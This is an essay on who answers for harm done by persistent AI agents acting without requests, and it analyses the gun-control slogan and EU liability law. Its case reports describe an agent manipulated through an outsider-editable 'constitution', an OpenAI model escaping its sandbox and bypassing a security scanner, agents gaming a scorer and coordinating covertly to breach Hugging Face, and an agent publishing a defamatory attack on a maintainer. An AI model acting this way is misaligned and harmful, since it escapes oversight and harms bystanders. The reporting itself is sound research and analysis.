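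Software faults may explain some of this. Timed jobs often failed to run until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, and a person often had to notice the failure and restart the job, or message the agent to check its email. But *Agents of Chaos* reports that even after the upgrade, the researchers did not see agents plan their own work in this way without explicit instructions. The relay took place two days before the upgrade, so Flux's job for checking messages, which had no end date, may not have run reliably.

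The looping experiment grew out of a false alarm. Two agents had appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. Someone who sees only the agents' messages can easily overestimate how much they do alone.

When an agent did keep acting on an earlier instruction, the trouble often looked like an ordinary programming bug. One owner told an agent to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction didn't define when a message was finished with. The researchers revised the wording over several days and eventually limited the agent to unread mail.

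Messages from people caused more trouble than timers did. Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, demanded that it leave the Discord server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it kept responding whenever somebody wrote to it, because each message started a run and Ash couldn't block messages. The episode ended when Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash replied that it would stay.

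Another researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link in its memory file to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. This let an outsider write standing instructions for someone else's agent. One instruction the researcher added later was to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash acted on the additions only after the researcher sent a message asking it to read and follow the document. Even then, it refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the text until it complied. Ash then shared the link with another agent, which nobody had asked it to do.

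Shapira and colleagues place their agents at the third of six levels on a scale of autonomy. Agents at that level can carry out well-defined subtasks but can't reliably tell when a situation is beyond them and should be handed to a person. Consistent with this, the agents seldom started projects, but when they received a badly specified task, they completed it in ways a careful assistant would have questioned.

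The researchers wanted to establish that certain failures exist, and one example of each is enough for that. The study can't show how common these failures are. The researchers also ran many more trials than they reported, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the attacks.

### How long people leave agents alone

In ordinary use, most stretches of unsupervised work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

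In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users were probably also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays to more routine work.

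By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in over 40%. The share of actions that went through without individual approval could well be higher, since long sessions contain more actions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

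Claude Code also often stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The agents at Northeastern also tended to go back to a person, a behavior Anthropic says it trains for. But an agent that asks a question at 03:30 gets no answer until morning.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built, and used Claude to rate each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. In the sample, 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. The household agent's email to the swimming club might also count as irreversible, because Anthropic's example of such an action is emailing a customer.

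One group of these tool calls came from heartbeats, in which agents checked the health and status of computer systems. The calls scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest of any group, but only 1.1 for risk. This is good evidence that much of what agents do between requests is dull, and the household agent's 46 uneventful runs would look much the same. But because 1.1 is an average, there could still be a few dangerous calls among thousands of harmless ones.

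Human involvement was also less common on more complex tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

The figures on turns, approvals and interruptions come from interactive sessions, in which a person has just asked for something, so they don't cover runs that start while nobody is at the keyboard. A later analysis by Anthropic, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, is also limited to interactive sessions. The sample of tool calls probably includes scheduled runs, as the heartbeat group suggests, but Anthropic had no reliable way to group customers' calls into sessions, so it could not count the runs that began without a request or measure how long they lasted. Its customers may also have people reviewing the work in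 ways that Anthropic can't see, in which case the 73% figure would be too low.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The agents at Northeastern tended to ask for help when they got stuck. A model that keeps trying behaves differently, even when a person has started the run and told it what to do. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described such a model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. OpenAI had designed it to work by itself for very long periods, and only OpenAI staff could use it.

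In one test, staff gave the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules, which it also had, required entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model found a real improvement to the training method. It then spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet, and submitted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

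OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The consequences were mild, since the contest gained a better method. But closing the submission did not undo the release of the idea, and it would not have undone the release of confidential information if the model had published any.

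People had asked for the GitHub post in a written text, so "unrequested" describes it only loosely. The model followed that text over a more specific instruction from the staff who had started the run, and broke through a barrier to do so. It chose only how to reach the goal that people had set.

In another incident, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner. It described what it was doing in its comments to the user, so a user reading along could have objected, but one who had left it to work for the afternoon would have found out later.

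After incidents like these, OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model. It trained the model to keep track of instructions better over long runs and built a monitor that looks at a run as a whole, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each step looks fine. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to explore some that belonged to other employees.

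OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, though this is the company's assessment of its own model under close monitoring. According to OpenAI, its previous models would stop at such obstacles and return to the user, while this one often kept trying. This matters for the February findings because it shows that the tendency to stop and ask depends on the model, and could be weaker in the next ones.

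### The Hugging Face breach

On the day it published that account, OpenAI was discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part.

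The incident began with a routine test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Staff launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and told each one to break into a practice target through one specified weakness, warning that any other approach would fail. The agents received no further instructions from a person. The test's creators estimated that for roughly 30–40% of the targets, the specified weakness could not be used to break in.

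OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. While looking, they discovered that they could leave notes for one another on a shared server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

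Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they seem to have been looking mostly for information about how the scorer worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

Once an agent had found the board, it also received instructions from other agents. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have done this because training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigators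 did not test this explanation.

A message on the board worked much like a request, but no person had written it. This makes it hard to compare the number of human acts with their effects. Staff chose how many agents to launch, but nobody set the number of assignments the agents would give each other.

The board also worked as a shared memory. Agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found messages that other agents had left since the 8th and continued those agents' projects. Each agent did a single long run, with no heartbeat or schedule, but the shared work could continue after any one run ended.

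OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. Its technical report on the incident dates the first such board to May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a different run of the same test. The staff on call found that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from this episode.

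Having people present did not help, because they did not see how serious the activity was. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The attack then wound down, a week before OpenAI acted. Meanwhile, other agent activity had moved to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI detected something suspicious on 19 July and took its first containment measures the next day.

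According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

This case may not generalise. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, which OpenAI says would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators did not test this claim, but they thought the filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long, and they found mistakes in those agents' work. Their counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they estimate that they had a little over 90% of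 the activity on the board, but their descriptions of why the agents acted are less certain.

### Why these cases give no rate of harm

Parents deciding whether to leave an agent's heartbeat on would want to know how often the agent does damage. That rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure, or opportunities for harm, which can be counted in requests, runs or hours.

Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches in 2,016 agent-hours (six agents running for two weeks), or about one every 200 hours. But that rate depends on how many people were trying to cause breaches, and twenty people spent the two weeks doing so. The rate might have doubled with forty people, or been zero with none. Breaches per attempt would be a better measure than breaches per hour, but nobody published a full count of attempts.

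About 700 of at least 20,000 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, or no more than about 3.5%. That rate can't be applied to other agents, because these had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and a shared server. The 700 also read the same board and took assignments from each other, so statistically the breach is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

Anthropic counted nearly a million tool calls but not how many of them caused harm. Harm doesn't depend only on whether an action can be reversed. An owner may want an irreversible action, and making a private document public for an hour can do lasting damage even though the setting can be changed back.

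The agents at Northeastern rarely started anything on their own, but that is limited evidence that such agents are safe. Suppose all six had woken every 30 minutes for two weeks, for a total of 4,032 heartbeats, and none of those runs had done any harm. If each run independently has a probability p of doing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 4,032 harmless runs would rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of p above about 0.07%.

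An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat wakes 17,520 times a year. If it did harm on 0.07% of those heartbeats, it would do harm about 13 times a year. Two weeks without a harmful heartbeat would be consistent with an agent that never does harm, but also with one that does harm about once a month. The real study supports an even weaker conclusion, because its heartbeats did not always work.

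## The argument that guns don't kill people, people do

Nobody knows how often persistent agents do harm. On one familiar view, that depends mostly on their owners, because tools do no harm by themselves. The view is best known from the American debate about gun control. New Global Politics' *Why guns are more than neutral objects* traces how "Guns don't kill people, people do" became an unofficial slogan of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun owners' lobby. In 2019, after two shootings that killed or wounded more than 80 people, President Trump said that "mental illness and hatred" pull the trigger, "not the gun".

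Written out in full, the slogan is an argument:

1. A gun has no effect until a person uses it.
2. That person's choice settles whether the effect is harm.
3. So people, not guns, cause the harm.
4. So rules should aim at people.

The argument applies easily to a chatbot. A chatbot produces nothing until somebody types, and that person decides whether to ask for a birthday poem or a fraudulent email. On this view, the law should target fraudsters, not the software.

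The argument's last step is weak even if everything before it is true, because changing the object might be an easier way to prevent a harm, whoever causes it. A parent who leaves pills on the table is at fault if a toddler eats them, but a rule about bottle caps may well prevent more poisonings than a rule about parents.

### Neutral technology

Philosophers discuss a more general claim, the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only people's uses of technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and Heyndels remarks that explicit defences are hard to find. One clear exception is a 2014 essay by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, which takes the gun slogan as its title.

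Pitt gives three reasons. First, he says nobody has identified an observable feature that would show that an object contains a value. Someone who takes a gun apart finds a barrel, a spring and a firing pin, but no value. Second, he follows pragmatism in treating values as whatever motivates people to act, and a gun has no motives. Third, every decision involves values, so values enter through the people who decide. Pitt accepts that designers have ends in mind when they build things, but he denies that the finished object contains those ends.

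According to an essay published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, the thesis seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for what others do with their inventions, and it favours letting people invent freely. Academics still dispute the thesis. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess an exchange between Pitt and another philosopher, David Morrow.

The claim that guns are neutral, meaning that they contain no values, is different from the slogan's first premise, that a gun has no effect until a person uses it. On Pitt's account, a landmine contains no more values than a hammer does, yet it kills people when nobody is using it. An AI agent that acts without a request is therefore not a counterexample to Pitt. Likewise, proving that guns contain values would not show that they have effects without a user. Most of the older criticism did not challenge the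 first premise and attacked the other steps instead.

### What was already wrong with it for guns

The second premise, that the person's choice determines whether there is harm, can be checked against data. In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that taking away guns would prevent few killings, because an attacker without a gun would use another weapon. Ten years later, in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, Zimring tested this idea on Chicago police records.

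Wolfgang's claim is plausible for a hired killer, who will find another way to kill if he has no gun. Zimring, a law professor, doubted that most killers were so determined. In 1967, 82% of Chicago's homicides grew out of altercations, such as domestic rows or fights over money or drink. In 54% of cases the police noted that the attacker, the victim or both had been drinking. Of the people who died of gunshots, 70% had a single wound, so most of their attackers had probably stopped with bullets left, when someone set on killing would presumably have kept firing.

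Zimring then compared gun attacks with attacks using knives, the likeliest substitute. The rates in the last column count each death as an attack.

| Chicago, 1965–67 | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Guns | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

A gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a knife attack. If all 6,360 gun attackers had used knives and killed at the knife rate, about 150 people would have died instead of 777.

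That calculation assumes that the gun attackers were no more determined than the knife attackers, and Zimring's evidence suggests that this is right. People who want someone dead may choose guns, and many knife attacks may be half-hearted, but he calculated that over 75% of the reported knife attacks would have to be half-hearted for this to explain the whole gap. In four weeks of records from late 1967, about 70% of knife attacks wounded a vital area, such as the chest or abdomen, compared with 56% of gun attacks, or about 64% if shots that missed are excluded. The knife attackers therefore seem to have been at least as serious, though a stab wound is better evidence of aim than a bullet wound is.

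Reason (1977), a libertarian magazine, cited two authors who rejected Zimring's method. It also suggested that Americans might do less damage with knives because they are culturally reluctant to rely on them. If so, the gap could narrow once attackers without guns got used to knives. But *Firearms and Violence*, a later review, describes a generation of studies whose results suggest that guns make attacks deadlier. It also reports that offenders used guns in 28% of serious violent crimes and 71.5% of homicides. That contrast alone would fit either explanation, which is why Zimring's checks on how serious the attackers were matter so much.

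The choice to attack someone, then, does not settle whether they die. The weapon makes a large difference.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour objected to the third step, that people rather than guns cause the harm. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) set out to "give activity back to objects". He returned to the theme in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a book chapter whose main example is the gun slogan. Latour rejects both the NRA's version and the opposite slogan, that guns kill people. In his example, someone who only wants to hurt another person picks up a gun and now wants to kill, a goal that neither the person nor the gun had before. Latour calls the new actor a "citizen-gun" and concludes that responsibility must be shared among everything that took part. He makes the same point about aircraft by saying that the US Air Force flies, rather than the B-52.

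Zimring's figures suggest that the same anger does more damage with a gun. They don't test Latour's claim that the gun changes what the angry person wants, and police records contain little about that. Latour's conclusion is also hard to act on, because a gun can't be punished. It is more useful as a reminder to consider people other than the gunman, such as whoever sold the weapon.

The political theorist Langdon Winner was more interested in design. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is famous for the example of low road bridges on Long Island, built under the planner Robert Moses. Buses could not pass under them, and Winner says this kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. If that is right, the design excluded people for decades, whatever the drivers wanted. Pitt points out that the history is in dispute and cites an article by Woolgar and Cooper whose title includes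 the bridges among "urban legends". Winner's general point doesn't depend on the bridges, since a flight of steps keeps out people in wheelchairs even if everyone in the building wants them to come in.

A similar argument applies to guns across a whole country. *On Guns and other Devices* describes a society where guns circulate freely as a different place from one that controls them strictly, and no single gun owner chose that difference.

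None of these objections depends on a machine acting by itself. Someone held the weapon in each of the 22,878 attacks Zimring counted, and Latour's citizen pulls the trigger. People who find the objections persuasive had reason to give up the slogan decades before anyone sold an AI agent, while others will need a different reason to give it up for AI.

### Four guns

A thought experiment can separate what persistence adds from what was already wrong. A homeowner worried about burglars buys four guns, one after another. The guns fire the same bullets and differ only in what makes them fire.

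The first is an ordinary pistol. The homeowner hears a noise, goes downstairs, aims at a figure in the kitchen and fires. The pistol would have stayed in the drawer if the homeowner had not acted, so the first premise holds. Zimring's objection to the second premise applies here as it did in Chicago, because the person in the kitchen would have been more likely to survive an attack with a knife.

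The second gun is bolted to a post in the garden. A timer fires it at the same spot on the fence at two o'clock every night, while the homeowner is asleep. The gun has effects when nobody is using it, so the first premise is false in the sense the slogan needs. The second premise mostly holds. The homeowner chose the spot, the hour and one shot a night, and knew that somebody might be climbing the fence. If the shot killed a neighbour, most of us would blame the homeowner at least as readily as for the shooting in the kitchen. A person can be fully to blame for a shot fired while they were asleep, so the failure of the first premise does not by itself excuse anyone.

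The third gun has a camera and an AI model. Every half hour it turns on and sends the model a picture of the garden with the instruction "protect the house". The model outputs either "fire" or "hold". At 03:30 somebody is at the back door, who could be a burglar or the homeowner's teenage son without his keys. The homeowner has made no decision about this person and did not know anyone would come.

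The second premise fails here. The homeowner made an earlier and much vaguer choice, and the model's output settles the rest. The argument does not depend on whether that output counts as a choice, only on the fact that no person made it. The slogan would still hold if the homeowner had given the same three words as instructions to a hired guard, and the guard had shot the boy, because the guard would be the person who killed him, whereas the third gun has no person in that position.

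As with the household agent, the problem comes mostly from the vagueness of the instruction. The owner of a spring gun can at least say in advance what will set it off. The IEET essay makes a related distinction between ordinary guns, which make killing more likely, and autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves.

Apart from the gun, this arrangement is an ordinary heartbeat, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes as "periodic agent turns". An agent with a mailbox can do far less damage than one with a gun, but both owners leave the same amount for the agent to decide after they go to bed.

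The fourth gun can also order parts and have more guns installed. After a month, there is one at the end of the lane, because burglars come that way, and the homeowner doesn't know about it. If that gun shoots a cyclist, the homeowner is still one of the causes, but only through a series of outputs that no person read. "People cause the harm" is then true only in a weak sense. The fourth step is also doubtful, at least in its simplest form, because a homeowner who obeys an order to take down their gun leaves the one in the lane standing. A rule against selling guns that can install other guns would have prevented the problem, but it would apply to the manufacturer.

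### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A real case from February 2026 resembles the third gun, although the injury was to a man's reputation. An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the offer. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to stand behind each new contribution, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Willison (2026) noted that the task was also labeled "Good first issue", a label software projects use for jobs suited to newcomers.

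The agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists what it did next. It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while the agent's would have been 36% (from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds). It published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it under the closed pull request. The first link didn't work, so it deleted that comment and posted another. The log includes the lesson "Research is weaponizable".

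The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh says the agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, stated invented details as fact, and blamed his decision on insecurity and fear of competition. The agent later posted an apology but did not take the attack down.

Most of these actions left public traces on GitHub, so there is little doubt that they happened. The log is weaker evidence of why they happened, because the model wrote its explanations afterwards and in the same combative style as the attack.

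The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days later, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. The owner called the project "a kind of social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in such software, fix them and offer the fixes. The owner also told it to blog often about its work and to schedule its own activity by creating and managing timed reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to issues.

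After that, the owner mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agents in the Northeastern study tended to go back to their owners for instructions. This one seems to have done the same, and its owner told it to stop asking.

The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner also seems to deny telling the agent what to say, but the sentence as Shambaugh quotes it lacks the word "not", presumably by mistake. The owner says their only reply when the agent passed on the angry reactions was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* points out that the owner has not explained why the agent then kept running for six days.

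The agent also had a personality file, SOUL.md, which worked as a standing instruction. It opened by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions included "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in it mentioned attacking anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks, and this was a page of plain English.

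According to its owner, the agent chose the target, the research and the accusations, and decided to publish. It may also have written part of its own instructions. OpenClaw's standard instruction file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the owner does not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks some lines, with their spelling mistakes, read as if a person wrote them, and others as if a model did.

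Anyone can open the file containing the agent's standing instruction and read a list of values, which is awkward for Pitt, who doubts that anyone can point to the values in an artefact. Pitt could answer that words in a file are no more values than words on a poster are, and that the values belong to whoever wrote them. That is a fair answer for the line about free speech if the owner wrote it, as its misspelling of "amendment" suggests, but it would be harder to give for a line that the model wrote.

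The extent of human involvement in the attack remains disputed. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent produced it without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved and a person wrote it or had a chatbot write it.

Several things support the first possibility. According to Shambaugh's analysis of the GitHub data, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Two researched posts of around 1,000 words each came out faster than a person could have written them. The owner's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. However, nobody can verify the owner's story, the only public record is of activity on GitHub, and the owner could have messaged the agent at any point.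 Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story spreading, which gives a possible motive for a stunt, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

The 59 hours are good evidence that a program was doing the work. They are much weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, because a one-line message telling it to retaliate would have left the same record. The percentages are the victim's own judgement, argued carefully and fairly. If they are about right, there is a one-in-four chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack. If a person did, the slogan describes what happened quite well, and the best-known case of an agent attacking someone was a person using a tool.

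### What the slogan can still support

Even if the agent did act without direction, the slogan's defenders can still fairly reply that a person made the choices that led to the harm. The owner set the agent up, gave it accounts and a blog, told it to respond without asking, and left it running after it had attacked a stranger. Under Shambaugh's post, one reader compared the owner to someone who pulled the trigger without looking. Another disagreed and thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The case probably falls between the two. Telling the agent to answer its critics by itself goes well beyond leaving it lying around, but the owner had not picked a target and did not know there would be one.

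Some experts still describe AI in general as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view it as one that people can and should keep under their control. Something people can control may still act on its own at night. The Rathbun account became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, so the agent may well have been a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense throughout.

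The reply is correct about the decision to deploy an agent. If "use" includes that earlier decision, the first premise is true of every agent described so far.

But the slogan's second premise also requires that the same person's choice settle whether harm follows. We know most of what we need to judge a man once we learn that he fired a pistol at somebody. If we learn only that someone set up an agent to fix bugs in scientific software, we can't tell whether the result was a hundred useful repairs or an attack on a volunteer. The details of this set-up, particularly the order not to ask, are a reason to think the owner careless, but they don't amount to a decision to attack Scott Shambaugh.

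The defender can still conclude that rules should apply to people, but they will be different people. With a pistol or a chatbot, a rule can apply to the user at the moment of harm, forbidding them to shoot or to write the fraudulent email. When the attack appeared on the agent's blog, there may have been no such user. The last person known to have acted was the victim, Shambaugh, when he rejected the offer. A rule could have made a difference only earlier, if it applied to the owner who decided what the agent could publish without approval, or to the makers who decided what it could do by default.

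One reader of Shambaugh's post, who was promoting a rival product, described software that would have held the attack as a draft until the owner approved it. An owner can ask for this approval step, and a maker can include it by default. OpenClaw's makers also chose to supply a personality file that the agent may rewrite. Such choices partly determine what an agent does when nobody is there, so makers can't rely on the neutrality thesis as much as a hammer manufacturer can.

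Rules for makers have limits, though, because OpenClaw is free software that already runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and owners can change its settings. The companies behind the models are not well placed to oversee agents either. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Rules for owners work only if somebody can find the owner. Anyone can set up an OpenClaw agent without proving who they are. Shambaugh wants agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, and wants platforms such as GitHub to have a duty to enforce this. In his case, investigators had the agent's posts, its code and 59 hours of activity data, but they did not publicly identify the owner from any of it. They learned about the agent's set-up because the owner chose to write to Shambaugh, and the owner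 is still anonymous.

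## Who answers for an action nobody requested

If Scott Shambaugh found out who owned MJ Rathbun, he could sue. A court would then have to decide whether the owner must pay compensation for an attack they say they neither ordered nor read. Judges have dealt for centuries with harm that traps, animals and employees cause while the owner or employer is absent. Modern product law is less well prepared in one respect, because several of its tests concern how people use a product.

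### Legal tests built on use

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", among other factors. According to the preamble, this covers the use the maker intends, ordinary use given the design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It includes some misuse, such as when a machine's user has a lapse of concentration.

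The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, defines two similar terms. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems under the Act, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to assess the dangers of both, but a household assistant probably isn't in that class.

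Suppose the household agent has another standing instruction, to keep the photo storage below its limit. At three in the morning, it deletes 4,000 family photos that it has wrongly labelled as duplicates. Nobody is directing the agent at that moment the way a person directs a hammer.

Under the directive's test, a court would ask whether the maker could have foreseen that a family would give such an instruction and go to bed. The maker could have, because makers sell agents for that use. Under the AI Act, tidying up files would be part of the agent's "intended purpose" if the maker's documents cover it. Foreseeable misuse would matter if, for example, another company's agent had sent a message that led to the deletion.

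These tests still apply when the owner is asleep, provided that "use" includes setting the agent up and leaving it on. But foreseeing what the family will do is different from foreseeing what the agent will do. The deletion was a surprise even though the family behaved predictably.

The directive also requires a court to consider a product's ability to go on learning or acquire new features. According to its preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A court will presume a defect if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use "or under ordinary circumstances", so they may not have to show that anyone was using the agent.

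### Software that changes after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This is fair for a ladder, which the maker doesn't control after the sale. The European Union's directive removes the defence for defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates, if these are within the maker's control. Under the directive, a maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

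EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market from that date. If the family bought its agent in January 2027 and the photos disappeared in September, after the maker had replaced the model in May, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

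The law is less clear if the agent changed itself. In July it might have saved a note reading "Owner wants only one copy of each photo", which later runs followed. According to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the law then treats the modified system as a product that came onto the market on the day of the change. But the directive doesn't define learning, and saving a note doesn't change the model. The preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the meaning of "product", so the maker might argue that a note is only information.

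That argument looks weak because the maker sold software that was designed from the start to delete files based on its own notes. The maker could still try to prove that, while it controlled the product, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. After the incidents of 2026, that would be hard to prove for most of what agents do.

The directive's larger limits come from its definition of damage, which covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Losing the family photos would count, unless a free backup exists, but losing a freelancer's client files would not. European Union legislators also left out privacy breaches and pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage, so compensation for those would have to come from another law.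 An attack on someone's reputation would not be enough by itself either.

Free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity is exempt as well. This may exempt many people who write agent software, though a company that builds such software into a paid product can be liable for its defects. The maker can reduce what it owes only if the injured person was also at fault, so the family might get less if their own instruction was reckless. If an agent injures a stranger, the owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes.

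### Spring guns, tigers and errands

Under the older rules, a person can be liable for harm caused by a device that nobody was using at the time. In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse in Iowa, tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971) the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award to him, a third of it as punishment.

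Under the rule, people may not use a device to do to a trespasser what they would have no right to do in person, and nobody may shoot a man to protect some jars. The court's main reason was that human life matters more than property. The Brineys gained no extra rights by staying away. By the same reasoning, an owner who may not publish lies about a volunteer may not do so through an agent.

The Brineys chose the harm when they aimed the gun, so the rule would fit an agent that a landlord sets up to threaten tenants who pay late. It fits the agent MJ Rathbun poorly, because its owner told it to fix bugs in scientific software, which anyone may do in person.

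A tiger's keeper does not choose whom it bites, but under the common law must pay for the injuries even if the cage was a good one. This rule is called strict liability. Traditionally, it applies to a dog or a horse only if the keeper knew or should have known that the particular animal was dangerous, although many American states now make dog owners pay for the first bite as well. The justification is that the keeper has brought an unusual danger into the neighbourhood for their own benefit, and no amount of care removes it completely.

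Strict liability for animals partly suits agents, because nobody has to prove that the owner could have predicted the particular act. But most agents are not dangerous in the way a tiger is, and Anthropic's figures suggest that much of what they do between requests is routine. The rule also mainly concerns physical injury, while agents so far have mostly harmed data, finances and reputations.

The rule about known dangers would also work differently for agents. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but thousands of agents may run on the same model. So a single published incident could arguably put every owner on notice, and would certainly put the maker on notice.

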